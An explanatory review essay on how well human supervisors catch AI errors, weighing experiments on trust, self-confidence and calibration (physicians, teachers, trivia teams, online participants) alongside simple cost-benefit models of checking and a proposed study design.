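False alarms can reduce accuracy more than misses do. In the CORA experiment, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. The physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of these (64.3%) and kept their wrong answer in 61. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one from CORA only 17 times. When they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, they rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 cases.

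The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with CORA. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the same decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer, but they would also have let through all of CORA's errors. An employer who wants the highest average accuracy and one who wants a safeguard against the AI's mistakes may therefore want opposite behaviour from a supervisor.

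Rejecting good advice might come from a general distrust of machines. If so, people should be quicker to overrule a mark from an AI than the same mark from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested something close to this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always wrong, either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (it deserved 2). A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so nobody needed special knowledge to work out the fair mark. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

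A teacher who left the harsh mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Teachers ended up about 1.4 points off on average when that mark appeared to come from a colleague, and about 1.6 points off when it appeared to come from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with a colleague. For the lenient mark, teachers were 1.9 points off with a colleague and 1.8 with an AI, which is not a significant difference. Teachers therefore corrected the AI's harsh mark less than a colleague's, and its lenient mark about as much. If they had distrusted AI in general, they would have corrected its marks more in both cases.

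The effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or rated themselves as good with technology. The margins of error for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

It is also unclear why the teachers went easier on a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was a more able grader. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both the harsh and the lenient cases, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings after marking the work, so they may partly have been justifying what they had just done. Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the results can't show how often teachers reject a fair mark because it came from an AI.

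## Does a supervisor's overconfidence predict missed errors?

Few experiments record both supervisors' confidence and the errors they miss, so there is little evidence on this question. Whether overconfidence predicts more or fewer misses should also depend on what supervisors are overconfident about, because overrating the AI leads them to miss errors, while overrating their own answers leads mainly to false alarms.

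### Trust in the machine against confidence in oneself

The idea that these two kinds of confidence have opposing effects goes back to the engineering psychologists John Lee and Neville Moray, who studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or control the process by hand. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), his doctoral research with Moray, Lee had operators rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. A statistical model based on these two ratings and each operator's personal bias accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much they used each controller. Lee and Moray's 1994 paper of the same title concluded that operators tend to use the automation when they trust it more than themselves, and take over when the reverse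 is true.

If that is right, the gap between a supervisor's confidence in the AI and her confidence in herself matters more than the level of either. Suppose she thinks the AI is 90% accurate and she is 80% accurate, but the true figures are 80% and 70%. She is overconfident by 10 points in both, but she still defers to the more accurate party. Being overconfident in only one of them would do more harm.

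Lee's results show how much people used automation, but not how many errors they missed. The trust ratings also have no correct value, so we can't tell which operators trusted the controllers too much. However, one of his experiments found that operators monitored a controller more often when they didn't trust it. People therefore seem to check a machine less when they trust it, which would lead them to miss errors if the trust was undeserved.

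### When a check seems worth making

Confidence could also affect misses by changing whether a supervisor thinks a check is worth the trouble. The following model is only an illustration. A supervisor checks an output if

believed error rate × believed chance of detection × loss from a miss > cost of a check

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Each missed error costs $200, each check costs $4 of the supervisor's time, and a check actually catches 60% of errors. Checking an output is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average. That is more than the $4 it costs, so a well-informed supervisor checks everything, catching 30 errors and missing 20.

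| What the supervisor believes | Value of a check, as she sees it | Does she check? | Errors she expects to miss | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of outputs are wrong and she catches 60% (both true) | $6.00 | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Only 2% of outputs are wrong | $2.40 | No | 20 | 50 |
| She catches 95% of errors | $9.50 | Yes | 2.5 | 20 |
| She catches 30% of errors | $3.00 | No | 50 | 50 |

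The supervisor who overrates the AI doesn't check its work and misses all 50 errors. The one who overrates her own checking greatly underestimates how many errors got through, but she misses no more than the well-informed supervisor does. The one who underrates her checking decides it is pointless and also misses all 50. In this example, too little confidence in one's own checking leads to more missed errors than too much.

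That conclusion changes if supervisors can choose how hard to look, because overconfidence in their own checking can then lead them to choose a weaker check and miss more errors. Suppose that a thorough check still costs $4 and catches 60% of errors, while a glance costs $1 and catches 20%. The thorough check is the better choice, since it prevents $6 of losses for a net gain of $2, while the glance prevents $2 for a net gain of $1. But a supervisor who thinks that a glance catches 90% of errors will expect it to prevent $9 of losses, for a net gain of $8. Even a perfect thorough check would gain only $6, so she glances, and misses 40 errors instead of 20.

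Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, developed a much fuller model of the same decision. Their worker chooses whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI system. If she gives it to the AI, she also chooses how much effort to spend on verifying the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and when she catches one she has to redo the task herself. Her gain from verifying with effort s is

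(1 − pₐ) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − Cᵥ(s)

Here 1 − pₐ is the AI's error rate, φ(s) is the chance that effort s detects an error, and Cᵥ(s) is the cost of that effort. The term in square brackets is the value to her of catching an error. To get it, we add the benefit of success to the loss she avoids (b + ℓ), multiply by the chance that she gets the task right when she redoes it (p_w), and subtract the cost of redoing it (C_w). This is the rule above with adjustable effort and a realistic cost of fixing the errors she finds.

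Huang and colleagues prove that the best choice is always one of three: doing the task oneself, delegating and verifying, or delegating without verifying. A tiny difference in ability can switch a worker from one to another. A worker whose beliefs are all accurate may also not verify, because she has less at stake than her employer. In their main example, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 units to the employer and 14 to the worker. Similarly, if the supervisor in the simple model bore only half of each $200 loss, a check would be worth $3 to her, and she would sensibly skip it and let all 50 errors through. So a manager who finds many unchecked errors can't conclude from them that the supervisor was overconfident.

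The paper also covers workers who misjudge the AI's accuracy. When the AI was right 65% of the time but workers believed it was right 70% of the time, more of them delegated when they shouldn't have. When workers believed it was right 60% of the time, more did the work by hand, which prevented some harm but also lost some of the AI's benefits.

One result from Huang and colleagues suggests what might happen when workers overestimate their ability to detect errors, although their model doesn't include such workers. As workers get better at detecting errors, some of them switch from doing tasks themselves to delegating and verifying, and a few do so before they are good enough for the switch to benefit their employer. A worker who only thought she was good at detecting errors would presumably switch even earlier. She would then face more AI errors than before and catch fewer of them than she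 expected.

### A correlation that fits opposite explanations

Ma and colleagues asked 94 online participants to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, given eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and education. For each of 20 people, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating between 50% and 100%. They then saw a prediction from a simple statistical model and gave a final answer. The model was wrong about five of the 20 people.

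Ma and colleagues found that participants with poorly calibrated self-confidence, measured by expected calibration error (ECE), tended to miss more of the model's errors. ECE had a rank correlation of 0.343 with over-reliance, which is the share of the model's five wrong predictions on which the participant's final answer was also wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, this share is the miss rate. Participants with higher ECE also under-relied on the model more, with a correlation of 0.404.

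Ma and colleagues' finding doesn't show that *overconfident* people missed more errors, because ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, not its direction. If overconfident participants dismissed the model's advice and underconfident ones followed it blindly, ECE would be correlated with both faults across the whole group, as the study found. This could happen even if the overconfident participants missed no more errors than the well-calibrated ones.

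Differences in skill could produce the same correlations. If everyone reported 75% confidence on every question, participants who were right 75% of the time would have an ECE of zero, and those who were right 55% of the time would have an ECE of 0.20. The less skilled participants would also tend to give more wrong final answers, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. ECE would then be correlated with over-reliance and under-reliance even though everyone was equally confident. Ma and colleagues didn't adjust for skill in this analysis.

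Twenty answers are also a very small sample for estimating a person's ECE. A perfectly calibrated person who spread her 20 answers evenly over five levels of confidence between 50% and 100% would still have an average ECE of about 0.16, purely by chance. Someone who happens to get more of her first answers wrong than expected will usually keep some of them as final answers, so the same bad luck can raise both her ECE and her apparent over-reliance.

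Ma and colleagues also compared individual answers. When a participant's first answer differed from the model's, the final answer was wrong more often if the participant had been confident and wrong, or unsure and right, than if confidence and correctness had matched. This supports the broad claim that people use advice badly when they misjudge their own answers. But the analysis again groups overconfidence and underconfidence together, so it doesn't show which of them leads to missed errors.

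The study also varied whether participants saw the model's confidence. Those who saw it over-relied less and under-relied more, and their accuracy didn't change significantly. In signal detection terms, this looks like a shift in criterion rather than an improvement in sensitivity. The expected calibration error (ECE) of their self-confidence didn't change significantly either, so miss rates can change while calibration stays about the same.

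In a later experiment by the same researchers, calibrating participants' self-confidence reduced their under-reliance but not their over-reliance. This fits the idea that self-confidence mainly affects whether people reject good advice.

### People who overestimated their scores

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured whether people overestimated or underestimated their own performance. They gave 249 online participants difficult logic questions, each with a short passage and four possible answers. In one, participants had to pick the fact that would most strengthen a physician's argument about how common ulcers are. Participants answered each question alone, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was right on four questions in each batch of six. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

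The researchers divided participants according to whether they had underestimated, accurately estimated or overestimated their score on the first batch.

| First batch of six questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
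| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

As the researchers predicted, people who overestimated themselves relied less on the AI. They switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people with accurate estimates.

The last row of the table is harder to explain. Overestimators rejected more good advice, but they were no better at resisting bad advice. They kept their correct answers only 27% of the time, far below the 67% for people who underestimated themselves, though not significantly different from the 41% for people with accurate estimates. If overestimators simply had too much faith in their own answers, they should have kept the correct ones most often.

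The obvious explanation is a difference in skill. Of the 63 lowest scorers, 46 overestimated themselves, compared with 7 of the 63 highest scorers. He and colleagues interpret this as the Dunning-Kruger effect, whose cause researchers dispute. Whatever the cause, comparing overestimators with underestimators largely means comparing low scorers with high scorers. A person who guessed the right answer, or reached it by shaky reasoning, has little basis for rejecting a plausible wrong suggestion.

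The last row is also based on very little data. Each batch contained only two pieces of wrong advice, so a participant's result could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Anyone who got neither of those questions right at first has no result, and counting them as zero would make the weakest group look worse.

A more serious problem is that the researchers grouped participants by comparing their estimates with scores that already included the effect of the AI's advice. Suppose two people would each get two questions right alone, and both estimate that they got four right with the AI. The first follows all of its advice and scores four, so her estimate counts as accurate. The second ignores all of it and scores two, so she counts as an overestimator. She is in that group because she ignored the advice, and her self-confidence may have been no higher than the first person's. This could explain some of the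 link between overestimation and under-reliance.

About half of the participants had a tutorial between the two batches. They answered four practice questions, saw the right answers and, when they were wrong, read an explanation of why. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback. The results also supported the second hypothesis, that the tutorial would make people's estimates of their own scores more accurate. Among the 87 tutorial participants who had misjudged their first score, the average error in their estimates fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14.

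The third hypothesis, that these people would then rely on the AI more appropriately, got only partial support. Overestimators kept more of their right answers against wrong advice (52%, up from 29%) and accepted more right advice (36%, up from 24%). These improvements weren't significant under the stricter threshold the researchers set because they ran several tests. Underestimators got significantly worse. They kept fewer of their right answers against wrong advice (30%, down from 72%), and their overall accuracy fell from 73% to 55%.

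He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial made these people overconfident, or put them off the AI by showing them its mistakes. A simpler possibility is regression to the mean. Someone who does unusually well by luck is likely to have underestimated her score, and she will probably do worse next time with or without a tutorial. The reverse applies to overestimators. The before-and-after comparisons include only people who had the tutorial, so they can't separate its effect from luck.

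The fourth hypothesis was that the tutorial, together with highlighted passages explaining the AI's advice, would improve performance on the second batch. Across all participants, the tutorial and the highlighting made no significant difference, either separately or together.

He and colleagues also report a strong correlation (−0.77) between changes in overestimators' self-assessment and changes in their accuracy. They conclude that better calibration explains 59% of the improvement in accuracy. But they define self-assessment as a person's estimated score minus their actual score. Anyone whose actual score rises while their estimate stays the same will therefore appear better calibrated, so a large correlation was almost guaranteed.

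### Skilled people reject good advice too

If low skill alone explained poor use of AI, strong performers should use it well. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players formed nine teams and worked with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI teammates' answers, stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%.

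Skill at trivia didn't predict skill at using the AI. Teams of middling ability best balanced over-relying and under-relying on it, while at least one strong team under-relied and at least one weak team over-relied. In another part of the game, AI teammates could answer on their own unless the team muted them. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting them, and the exception was a strong team that muted them too readily.

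Gor and colleagues suggest that expertise makes people overconfident in their first answers, which would fit the idea that people reject good advice because they overrate themselves. But they ranked the teams by skill and didn't measure how far each team's confidence exceeded its accuracy. With nine teams, a couple of unusual ones could also create an apparent pattern.

Their results seem to conflict with those of He and colleagues, whose lowest scorers rejected the AI's advice most often. One possible reason is that the trivia players had competed for an average of 3.2 years and regularly learned whether their answers were right, so weak teams may have known they were weak and deferred to the AI. Online participants answering unfamiliar logic questions have no such history of feedback. Neither study tested this explanation.

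The tournament also shows why over-reliance and misses need separate counts. Gor and colleagues report an over-reliance rate of only 1.7%, but this covers only cases where a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one. In about half of all cases, the team had no answer or wasn't confident in it. Teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Wrong answers accepted this way made up roughly 13% of all cases, while teams abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in fewer than 1%. Most of the AI errors that got through were therefore accepted by players who were unsure of themselves. Deferring was sensible because the AI was usually right, and having less confidence in their own answers wouldn't have helped them.

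Agreement from an AI teammate could also reinforce a team's mistake. When one of the two AI agents confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time. The same team could therefore look stubborn or gullible depending on which answers the agents gave, and a general measure of overconfidence wouldn't capture this.

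Low confidence in the AI doesn't reliably prevent misses either. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right on eight out of ten. On average, participants thought it was right on about 5.8. The worst-performing quarter estimated 4.7 and the best-performing quarter estimated 6.9, so the weakest participants underrated the AI the most. Yet they were worse than the best performers both at keeping right answers against wrong advice and at accepting right advice. The researchers again grouped participants by accuracy after advice, which makes some difference of this kind inevitable. Still, if underrating the AI were enough to protect people from its errors, the weakest participants should have been better at rejecting its wrong advice.

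Low self-confidence doesn't have to cause missed errors. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2022), 132 people sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as cats, chairs and trucks. Each person worked with one of three AI classifiers: one less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. Participants did nearly as well as if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the classifier. Even when they reported low confidence, they were more accurate than they would have been if they had always followed the AI.

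These participants had two advantages that many supervisors lack. They were already experts at recognising cats and chairs, and they saw the right answer after every photograph. This feedback let them learn how good they and the classifier were, and when each tended to fail.

General ratings of confidence may also be poor predictors of how people treat a particular output. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants planned events and could ask an AI system for advice. They asked more often if they rated their own planning ability lower and the AI's helpfulness higher. But these ratings were unrelated to how much they relied on the advice they received. The evidence is limited because each participant received advice on only two trials. If the result holds more widely, an employer couldn't use a questionnaire about general confidence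 to find the supervisors who will miss the most errors.

### Confident approvals and confident diagnoses

The most direct evidence about supervisors who confidently approve faulty work comes from programming. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes worked correctly, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a silent defect, one with no obvious sign. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, actions, physiological signals and self-reports.

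Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Many had checked, but in generic ways that wouldn't reveal the particular fault. For example, someone might run a program on an ordinary input and see a sensible result, but the program might fail only on an empty file. Others never produced the evidence they needed, or misread evidence of the defect. In an earlier study with 12 people, participants accepted plausible outputs without evaluating them thoroughly, and recognised this only in retrospect.

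This resembles the third supervisor in the table above, who checks everything and has no idea how much she is missing. However, confidence didn't necessarily cause the misses. People usually approve an output because they think it is fine, and tend to keep looking if they are worried. So most misses will come with fairly high confidence, even if confident people are no more careless than anyone else. To show that overconfidence predicts misses, researchers would have to measure it before the supervisor sees the faulty output.

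AI advice can also raise people's confidence while making them less accurate. In one comparison in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), average confidence was 29.6 without AI advice and 75.9 with it, although the advice was usually wrong and people with access to it were less accurate. Pooled data from the two groups would show that confident people made more errors, but much of that relationship would come from the advice.

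In *Physicians' Diagnostic Accuracy, Confidence, and Resource Requests*, a 2013 experiment without AI, Meyer and colleagues asked 118 physicians to diagnose two easier and two harder written cases. The physicians diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly but only 5.8% of the harder ones, while their average confidence barely fell, from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests.

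In that last result, higher confidence was associated with less checking, which supports one step of the argument. It doesn't show that the more confident physicians made more errors than equally skilled but less confident colleagues. The accuracy figures also suggest that the physicians' confidence changed little with the difficulty of the case. If the same is true of supervisors, they would feel almost as sure when checking an AI system with subtle errors as when checking one with obvious errors, and would miss far more of the subtle ones.

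The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that experience helps radiologists overcome wrong suggestions, but its results don't separate self-confidence from skill.

It is hard to measure how well an individual checks an AI's work from ordinary performance data. Huang and colleagues, for example, fitted their model to records of one clinician who had assessed 38 patient cases from a chest X-ray dataset, both with and without AI. Alone, the clinician agreed with the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases. The AI alone did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI did so in 15, while taking about a third less time. Huang and colleagues estimate that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But that estimate depends on the one-case difference between the AI alone and the clinician with the AI. If the difference had been zero or two cases, the estimate would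 have been zero or about twice as high.

### What a decisive study would measure

None of these experiments shows whether, among equally skilled supervisors, the overconfident ones miss more AI errors. To find out, researchers could first measure supervisors' skill by having them judge cases without AI and rate their confidence in each answer. The researchers would then ask supervisors how often they expect the AI to be wrong and what share of its errors they expect to catch. Finally, supervisors would review new AI outputs with planted errors, while the researchers recorded misses, false alarms, the time spent on each output and the checks each supervisor made.

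A study would have to show each supervisor enough errors to estimate her miss rate. If her true miss rate is 50%, the standard error is about 35 percentage points with two errors, as in each batch of He and colleagues' logic questions, 22 points with five, as in Ma and colleagues' income task, and 11 points with 20. The study would also need about 200 supervisors to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2, and more if noisy measurements weakened the correlation. If only 1 in 50 outputs contained an error, each supervisor would have to review 1,000 outputs to see 20 errors, so 200 supervisors would have to do 200,000 reviews. This may be one reason researchers use small batches with high error rates.

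A correlation that remains after adjusting for skill could still have another cause, such as a personality trait that makes people both confident and impatient. To address this, the researchers could randomly choose which supervisors' confidence to raise and which to lower. For example, they could give half of the supervisors an easy practice set and the other half a hard one, without teaching either group anything useful, then have everyone review the same outputs. In a separate comparison, they could tell some supervisors the AI's true error rate and leave the others to guess.

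Comparing false alarms would help to show whether confidence had changed the supervisors' sensitivity (how well they tell errors from correct work) or their criterion (how readily they report an error). If the more confident group checked less thoroughly and missed more errors without raising fewer false alarms, overconfidence would have reduced their sensitivity, and making them less confident might help. If they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, at least part of the change would be in their criterion, and whether to reverse it would depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If neither rate changed, an employer would do better to improve the supervisors' skill or give them more time than to try to make them less confident.

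## Does working with AI make supervisors overconfident?

A supervisor's confidence depends partly on the AI system she is checking. She often sees its answer before she has worked out her own, along with an explanation that makes the answer sound reasonable. In most experiments on this, people became more confident when they worked with AI. This makes them overconfident only if their confidence rises more than their accuracy, and sometimes accuracy rises just as much.

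### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could check a model that knew more than they did. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first stated how likely each was to be right. They then read an answer with reasoning from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After researching the question online for about 20 minutes, without chatbots, they gave their final probabilities. The model was right on 36 of the 48 questions, or 75%.

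These participants grew more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to distinguish the two. But participants who had only the model's answer and the internet got 74% of the questions right, and they would have got 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain this, since they each spent up to 16 hours on research and were paid $17.50 a question.

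Participants' written comments suggest an explanation. Many treated a lack of contradicting information as confirmation of the AI's answer. One participant, who became more confident in a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one. Suppose that a model is right 75% of the time, and that research exposes a wrong answer with probability d but never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing wrong, the chance that the answer is right is

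0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − d))

If a supervisor's research exposes 80% of wrong answers, an answer in which it finds no error has a 94% chance of being right. If the research exposes only 20%, the chance is 79%, barely more than before the search. A supervisor who is overconfident in her own checking will therefore be overconfident in the AI. If she believes her research exposes 80% of wrong answers when it exposes only 20%, she will be 94% sure of the answer when she should be 79% sure.

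Weak research can't explain the whole result, though. A supervisor who starts out 75% confident in each answer, and knows that her research exposes only 20% of the wrong ones, will drop to 0% confidence on the ones it exposes and rise to 79% on all other answers. Her average confidence in wrong answers will therefore fall to 63%. In general, people who know how reliable the model is and weigh their findings correctly will, on average, lose confidence in its wrong answers, but these participants became more confident. They may have weighed the evidence badly or started out too doubtful of the model. Because the model gave only 12 wrong answers, a few unusually misleading questions may also have raised the average.

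Recchia and colleagues attribute the result to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because everyone in the randomised groups saw the model's answer before starting their research. To test whether the answer changed what people searched for or how they interpreted what they found, the experiment would need some participants to do their research before seeing the answer. Some comments also describe deference to the AI. One participant couldn't follow the legal material and sided with the AI because it was right more often than not.

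Half of the participants also received six guiding questions that the model had written to help with their research. For one Lojban translation, it suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each option. The guidance didn't help participants, who got 73% of the test questions right with it. Their confidence in the model's wrong answers rose as much as the other participants' did, and their confidence in its right answers rose less. Experts thought that only 39% of the guiding questions for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The study was designed to detect an improvement of about four test questions out of 48, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

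The first 67 participants did significantly worse with the guidance than without it. The other 39 received revised instructions and $15 for most right answers, and did about equally well with or without the guidance. Perhaps people follow a list of questions mechanically when they aren't paid for right answers, but participants weren't randomly assigned to the two waves.

### Seeing the case for both answers

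The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which 192 online participants each answered four questions on the same subjects. They could question GPT-3.5 freely but had no other sources. GPT-3.5's initial answers were right for three of each participant's four questions. Before the conversation, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

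The participants who went straight to the conversation got 69% of the questions right, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments first got 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score. They also moved less towards the model's answer, multiplying their odds on it by about 2.9 on average, compared with about 5 for the others. Someone who started out 50% confident in that answer would end at about 74% if they had read the arguments and 83% if they hadn't.

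Participants who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. If that holds up, people can miss fewer errors without raising more false alarms. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong. Reading both arguments also made people's Brier scores about 14% worse. The other group had sided more confidently with a model that was usually right, which improves a Brier score.

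Participants sometimes seemed to catch an error when the model had actually changed its answer. In 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In another 40, participants caught the model in a contradiction or pieced the answer together from its replies. That method wouldn't work on a model whose wrong answers are consistent.

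Earlier evidence had looked better in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, where people who could talk to a model outscored both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 attempts at the experiment's factual exam questions. Participants had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none. They could have produced this pattern simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

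Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, including 20% of those the model gets wrong. If she uses her own answers where she has them and accepts the model's answers elsewhere, she scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, 6 points more than the model alone. But she misses all the model's errors on questions she can't answer herself. If the model improves to 95%, she scores 96% with the same strategy and adds only 1 point.

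The reanalysis doesn't prove that Bowman's participants did this. People may have talked to the model for longer because a question was hard, and then got it wrong for the same reason. The experiment also included questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, so they could rarely have known the answers already. On these questions, the number of messages had no significant relationship with accuracy, and the simple strategy doesn't explain why people did well.

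### Higher scores and the same overestimate

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge their own scores when they use AI. Their paper, *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, appeared in a journal as *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first of two studies, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test, consulting ChatGPT at least once on each. On average, they scored 13.0 and thought they had scored 16.5. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7 over 100 attempts, and 3,543 people in an earlier study had averaged 9.5 without AI.

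On average, participants thought ChatGPT would have scored 17.7 alone, which was four points too high. Some of them must have entered impossible numbers, because the answers are spread too widely for a 20-question test, but the subgroups with a plausible spread also averaged about 18. Overrating the AI could therefore account for much of the overestimate of their joint score. Participants' average estimate of their own score without AI was 11.6 both before and after the test.

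The second study gives a reason to doubt that AI use caused the overestimates, although the Finnish research institute HIIT announced the findings under the title *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. In that study, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked without it, and the researchers promised both groups extra money for estimating their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
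|---|---|---|
| Score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' estimate of their score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Average confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers (0 to 100) | 83 | 73 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People who worked without AI overestimated their scores by about as much. ChatGPT raised the scores by 3.6 points and the estimates by 3.5. The group with ChatGPT was less overconfident about individual answers. These figures imply that its average confidence was about 85%, against 67% accuracy, a gap of 18 percentage points. Without AI, the gap was about 27 percentage points.

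ChatGPT's help didn't shrink the overestimate, even though people usually overestimate themselves less when they find a task easier. This could mean that using AI somewhat harms self-assessment and that the higher scores conceal the harm. The comparison also has a weakness, because Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked without AI but only 5 of the 250 who used it. Most of the exclusions were for finishing too fast.

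Confidence in wrong answers is more worrying for a supervisor. It was 10 points higher with ChatGPT, and almost as high as confidence in right answers. If these people had rechecked the answers they were least sure of, they would have found errors only a little more often than by choosing answers at random.

Participants also rated their own AI literacy, and those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their test scores more. The correlation was about 0.2 in both studies, so claimed understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Claimed practical skill with AI had no significant relationship with overestimation. These results don't show that learning about AI makes anyone overconfident, because people who overrate their test scores may also overrate their technical knowledge.

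AI advice can make people more confident even when it makes them less accurate, as it did in the experiment on people's willingness to say "I don't know". In contrast, ChatGPT answered about two thirds of the logic questions correctly, so the extra confidence it gave people was roughly justified. A supervisor who gets used to an AI system on work it does well may remain confident but become less accurate when they use it on work it does badly.

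### Confidence that comes from the AI's manner

Part of the extra confidence comes from features of an answer that are unrelated to whether it is right, such as its length. Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 people model-written explanations at three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers without making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When a person writes a long, detailed answer, it is often a sign of knowledge, because it is hard to write one about a subject you don't understand. But a model can write at any length on request, whether or not its answer is correct.

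Koch suggests in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) that a fluent explanation may also inflate people's sense of their own understanding, because following an explanation feels much like being able to produce it. This is plausible, but Steyvers and colleagues asked only about confidence in the model's answers, so their experiment can't confirm it.

Wording can also make people's confidence more accurate. When the models' explanations expressed doubt in cases of low internal confidence, people's confidence came closer to the models' real accuracy, and people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch also cites von Zahn and colleagues, who found that explanations showing where the model's reasoning differs from a person's own can help that person judge when to hand over a decision.

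A model's stated confidence can affect people's confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, gave 270 people the income task from Ma and colleagues' experiment. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI system and another 40 alone. Their accuracy without help was about 64%. The AI was right on 80% of its profiles, and its stated confidence averaged 80.4%.

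Participants always stated their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. Even so, their average self-confidence moved closer to 80% while they worked with the AI. After they went back to working alone, it was still closer to 80% than it had been at the start. People who only watched the AI make decisions moved about as much as those who used its advice. Their accuracy didn't change.

Three quarters of the participants were overconfident in their own answers but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence meant becoming more overconfident. Some who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, which reduced their overconfidence. At first, more accurate participants were also slightly more confident, but this relationship disappeared after they had worked with the AI.

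Li and colleagues did not have a group that judged all 120 profiles without AI. Most participants' confidence started below 80%, so practice alone could have raised it towards the AI's level. The drift was weaker among participants who learned after each profile whether they had been right, and so could compare their confidence with their results, which is some evidence against a pure practice effect. The fall in confidence among the most confident participants could be regression to the mean. A better test would give some participants an AI system that reported 60% confidence and others one that reported 95%.

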